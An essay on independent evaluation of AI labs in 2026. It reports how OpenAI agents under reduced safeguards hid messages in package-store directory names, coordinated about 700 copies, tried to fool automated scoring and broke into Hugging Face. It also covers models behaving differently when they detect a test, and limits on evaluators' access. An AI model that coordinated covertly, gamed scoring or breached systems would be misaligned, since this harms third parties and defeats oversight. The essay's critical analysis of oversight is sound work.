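Testing an agent with and without its production setup can give very different results. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 20% of runs without that setup and 0.2% with it. An evaluator who ran the production version 300 times would have about a 55% chance of seeing no misbehaviour (0.998^300 ≈ 0.55). OpenAI's comparison doesn't show which part of the setup caused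 the drop.

The lower number is relevant to someone who uses ChatGPT, but much less so to agents that a company runs internally, because they may lack the same safeguards. If they do, the version with reduced safeguards is the deployed system, and an evaluator who tests only the public product never sees it.

Switching safeguards off also creates risks. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model acted outside the intended boundaries of a test. So an evaluator who receives a less restricted model also needs a way to contain it.

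### Six days with the logs

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards. Afterwards, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices.

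The investigators needed records because the attack had already happened. Querying a model in August might have reproduced the attitude that led to the attack, but it could not have recovered the messages the agents sent in July. A single copy in a chat window also would not have behaved like more than a thousand copies that could message each other.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Shivam recounts in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that the agents got around this by leaving messages in Artifactory, a store for software packages. OpenAI took the store offline and rebuilt it in early July, after which the agents hid messages in the names of its directories. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

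One agent became an important coordinator. It posted about 10% of the assignments on the board during its active periods, and nine of the 30 agents whose records were sampled had received work that traced back to it. If the sample was random, the true share of agents who received such work was between 15% and 50%.

The records also contained evidence of motive. Many agents thought their assigned tasks were impossible and began looking for ways to fool the automated scoring system. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. An outsider who knew only that the agents had stolen credentials could easily have assumed they wanted them for their own sake.

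An evaluator might have caught the same behaviour beforehand by testing many agents with a shared channel, but only if someone had thought of that test.

The three researchers had too many records to read themselves. Even reading for eight hours on each of the six days, they would have had to get through about eight items a minute. They therefore gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the hacks, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They noticed no specific case of the model lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have detected it.

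Ordinary errors were a more immediate problem than deliberate deception. Hjalmar Wijk of METR called the AI analysis "very credulous" and said that the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Future investigators could measure this weakness by planting known events in a copy of the logs and counting how many the analysis finds, much as researchers plant objectives in models. This test would not rule out deliberate deception, because a model might recognise the planted events.

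OpenAI also decided what the investigators could look at. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, while Wijk and colleagues give the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes May, when, according to OpenAI's own investigation, agents were already leaving each other notes during training runs. The outside investigators' report is therefore much better evidence about how the attack unfolded than about how training produced agents that would attempt it.

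Reuters reports that the visit was supposed to last two days. It became three visits totaling six days, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Had the investigation ended after two days, they would have based their conclusions on the incomplete set.

OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report. METR and Redwood state that, except where noted, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, but admitted that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had influenced their judgement calls. I find this admission more troubling than the redactions, because readers can't see where the wording was toned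 down, as they can with a redaction.

Evaluators can also learn things from staff interviews that they cannot learn by querying a model. For a report published in November 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview researchers about how much AI was speeding up their work. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Nobody could get that figure from Claude's replies. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others develop AI faster.

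### When the model knows it is a test

Another advantage of logs of real activity over staged tests is that the model may not have been behaving for an examiner. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adapt its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this ability makes black-box tests for deception increasingly unreliable. Apollo, which specialises in such tests, wrote the piece with the auditing institute AVERI.

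The argument starts from models that mention the test in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, among others, speculated during evaluations that they were in one. To find out whether such thoughts affect behaviour, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3:

| Edit to o3's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove thoughts about being in a test | 13.2% | 24.2% |
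| Insert such thoughts | 24.5% | 18.6% |

The model behaved worse when it was not thinking about the test. The two experiments started from different rates, so their effect sizes can't be compared directly, but both effects were in the same direction.

Apollo then argues that reading a model's reasoning is not enough, because the model can recognise a test without writing that down. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. Using probes built from contrasting sets of prompts and a tool that puts activations into words, Anthropic found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model expressed. In a separate analysis with another such tool, signs of unspoken awareness appeared 16% of the time.

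Anthropic also tried to suppress the awareness, which is a form of steering. The idea is to find a direction *v* in the activations that stands for "this is a test" and weaken it while the model works. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* has length 1, one simple way to remove the direction completely is to replace *h* with

h − (h · v) v

The model then processes the same test with less of that signal. Anthropic found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour in both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview after such an intervention. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, activations, and the same steering tools the developer uses.

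This conclusion calls for caution because steering may change more than the model's belief about the test. If the direction also carries information about caution or about being watched, removing it could make the model less careful in real use too, so the steered behaviour would not show how the unsteered model behaves in deployment. A useful control is to remove random directions of similar strength and check whether behaviour worsens as much.

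The 6.5% figure is also hard to verify because nobody has an independent record of what the model recognised. A probe can respond to something that merely accompanies tests. In the sandbagging game, for example, the blue team found that its deception probes responded to double negatives.

Even if the figure of 6.5% of test runs is right, its importance depends on which runs the awareness occurs in. Suppose awareness always prevents misbehaviour. If it is as common in runs that would otherwise go wrong as in the rest, it hides about one failure in 15, which would hardly change a safety verdict. But awareness may be most common in scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, because these tend to look artificial. In that case, the same 6.5% could hide most of the failures.

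The o3 experiment, which has the clearest numbers, required the ability to edit the model's reasoning and did not involve activations. A developer could allow such edits without exposing the network. More realistic tests would also help, but evaluators would need records of how people use the system, which the developer also holds.

Apollo goes too far in saying that evaluators must assume awareness is always present and always materially affects the results. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that evaluators have fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some further goal. Apollo's request for parity is much easier to defend. If Anthropic considered an unsteered test insufficient for its own assessment of Mythos Preview, an outsider who can run only that test cannot confirm the assessment.

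### Employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators far more access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such access would let evaluators observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and talk directly to staff. Before users complained of flattery from GPT-4o, an evaluator with this access could have learned that the model's reward included a thumbs-up signal.

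Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. They also have a joint business group, announced in December 2025, that promotes Anthropic's tools to companies. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they assess.

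When NPR asked about the conflict, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture referred NPR to press releases that did not address it. Anthropic has been more open about paying Accenture for the evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Such funding would remove the direct payment, but not Accenture's interest in selling Claude.

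The sharpest dispute was over publication. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had apparently progressed.

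Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models work. If Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, counts as a new firm, Anthropic could block its reports.

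OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These terms are looser than those in its 2025 extracts, which required written approval before any publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before the findings are published. A short delay is reasonable when a report describes how to bypass a classifier, but less so when the finding is that a company broke a promise.

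### Four pilots at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The terms of these agreements are the most detailed so far. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes much of the announcement. At least three of the organisations have published their own accounts, including Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

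| Assessor | Question | Time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert control, and would anyone notice? | Six people, four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misaligned behaviour? | – | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | – |
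| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, safety documents | Own report, but nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What do the model's internals reveal during training? | – | Model internals | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

This is a big improvement on the earlier evaluations for an assessor who wants to know what training rewarded, because Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert control. Its listed access includes "relevant training data" but does not name reward models or reward signals. If OpenAI interprets the phrase narrowly, Apollo could see what a model did in training but not how highly each action scored.

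The access is still well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant each further request, and it approves the Transluce staff who take part. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thinks talking to staff helps evaluators find their blind spots.

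Apollo can speak freely only to staff on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. It can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the monitoring records. Without such proof, it could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and explain how this limited its conclusions.

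*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, criticises OpenAI's control over people and information. The article also notes that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. METR had argued in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

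Former OpenAI employees were among the harshest critics. Mikita Balesni, who had been a safety researcher there, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all, given Altman's public commitment. thezvi calls the four projects worthwhile but observes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

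OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. A spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep where it matters most for assessing important safety claims. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also says it gives assessors some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code.

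Both descriptions can be accurate, because an assessor may see a great deal about one training run and nothing about another. That is enough if the assessor's question is narrow, but employee-like access was supposed to help outsiders notice problems that nobody had planned to look for.

The limit on internal-only models is probably the most serious one for the public. The Hugging Face attack involved an internal research model, but if Transluce found similar tendencies in an internal-only model during its pilot, it could not publish the result. Its unredacted report would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work but does not answer to the public.

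In return, Transluce has secured an agreement that it will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This term would have improved most of the earlier evaluations. Apollo can also explain how redactions limit its findings. Readers of the final reports should therefore be able to tell whether an evaluator looked and found nothing or was unable to look, which a short system card summary seldom makes possible.

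As of late November 2026, METR and OpenAI have agreed only in principle to a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, and have not settled its scope. Transluce expects a follow-up of about eight weeks with broader access in early 2027, but the two sides have not finalised the details. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Faculty in September, it had not yet worked out what Faculty could see or how Faculty would report.
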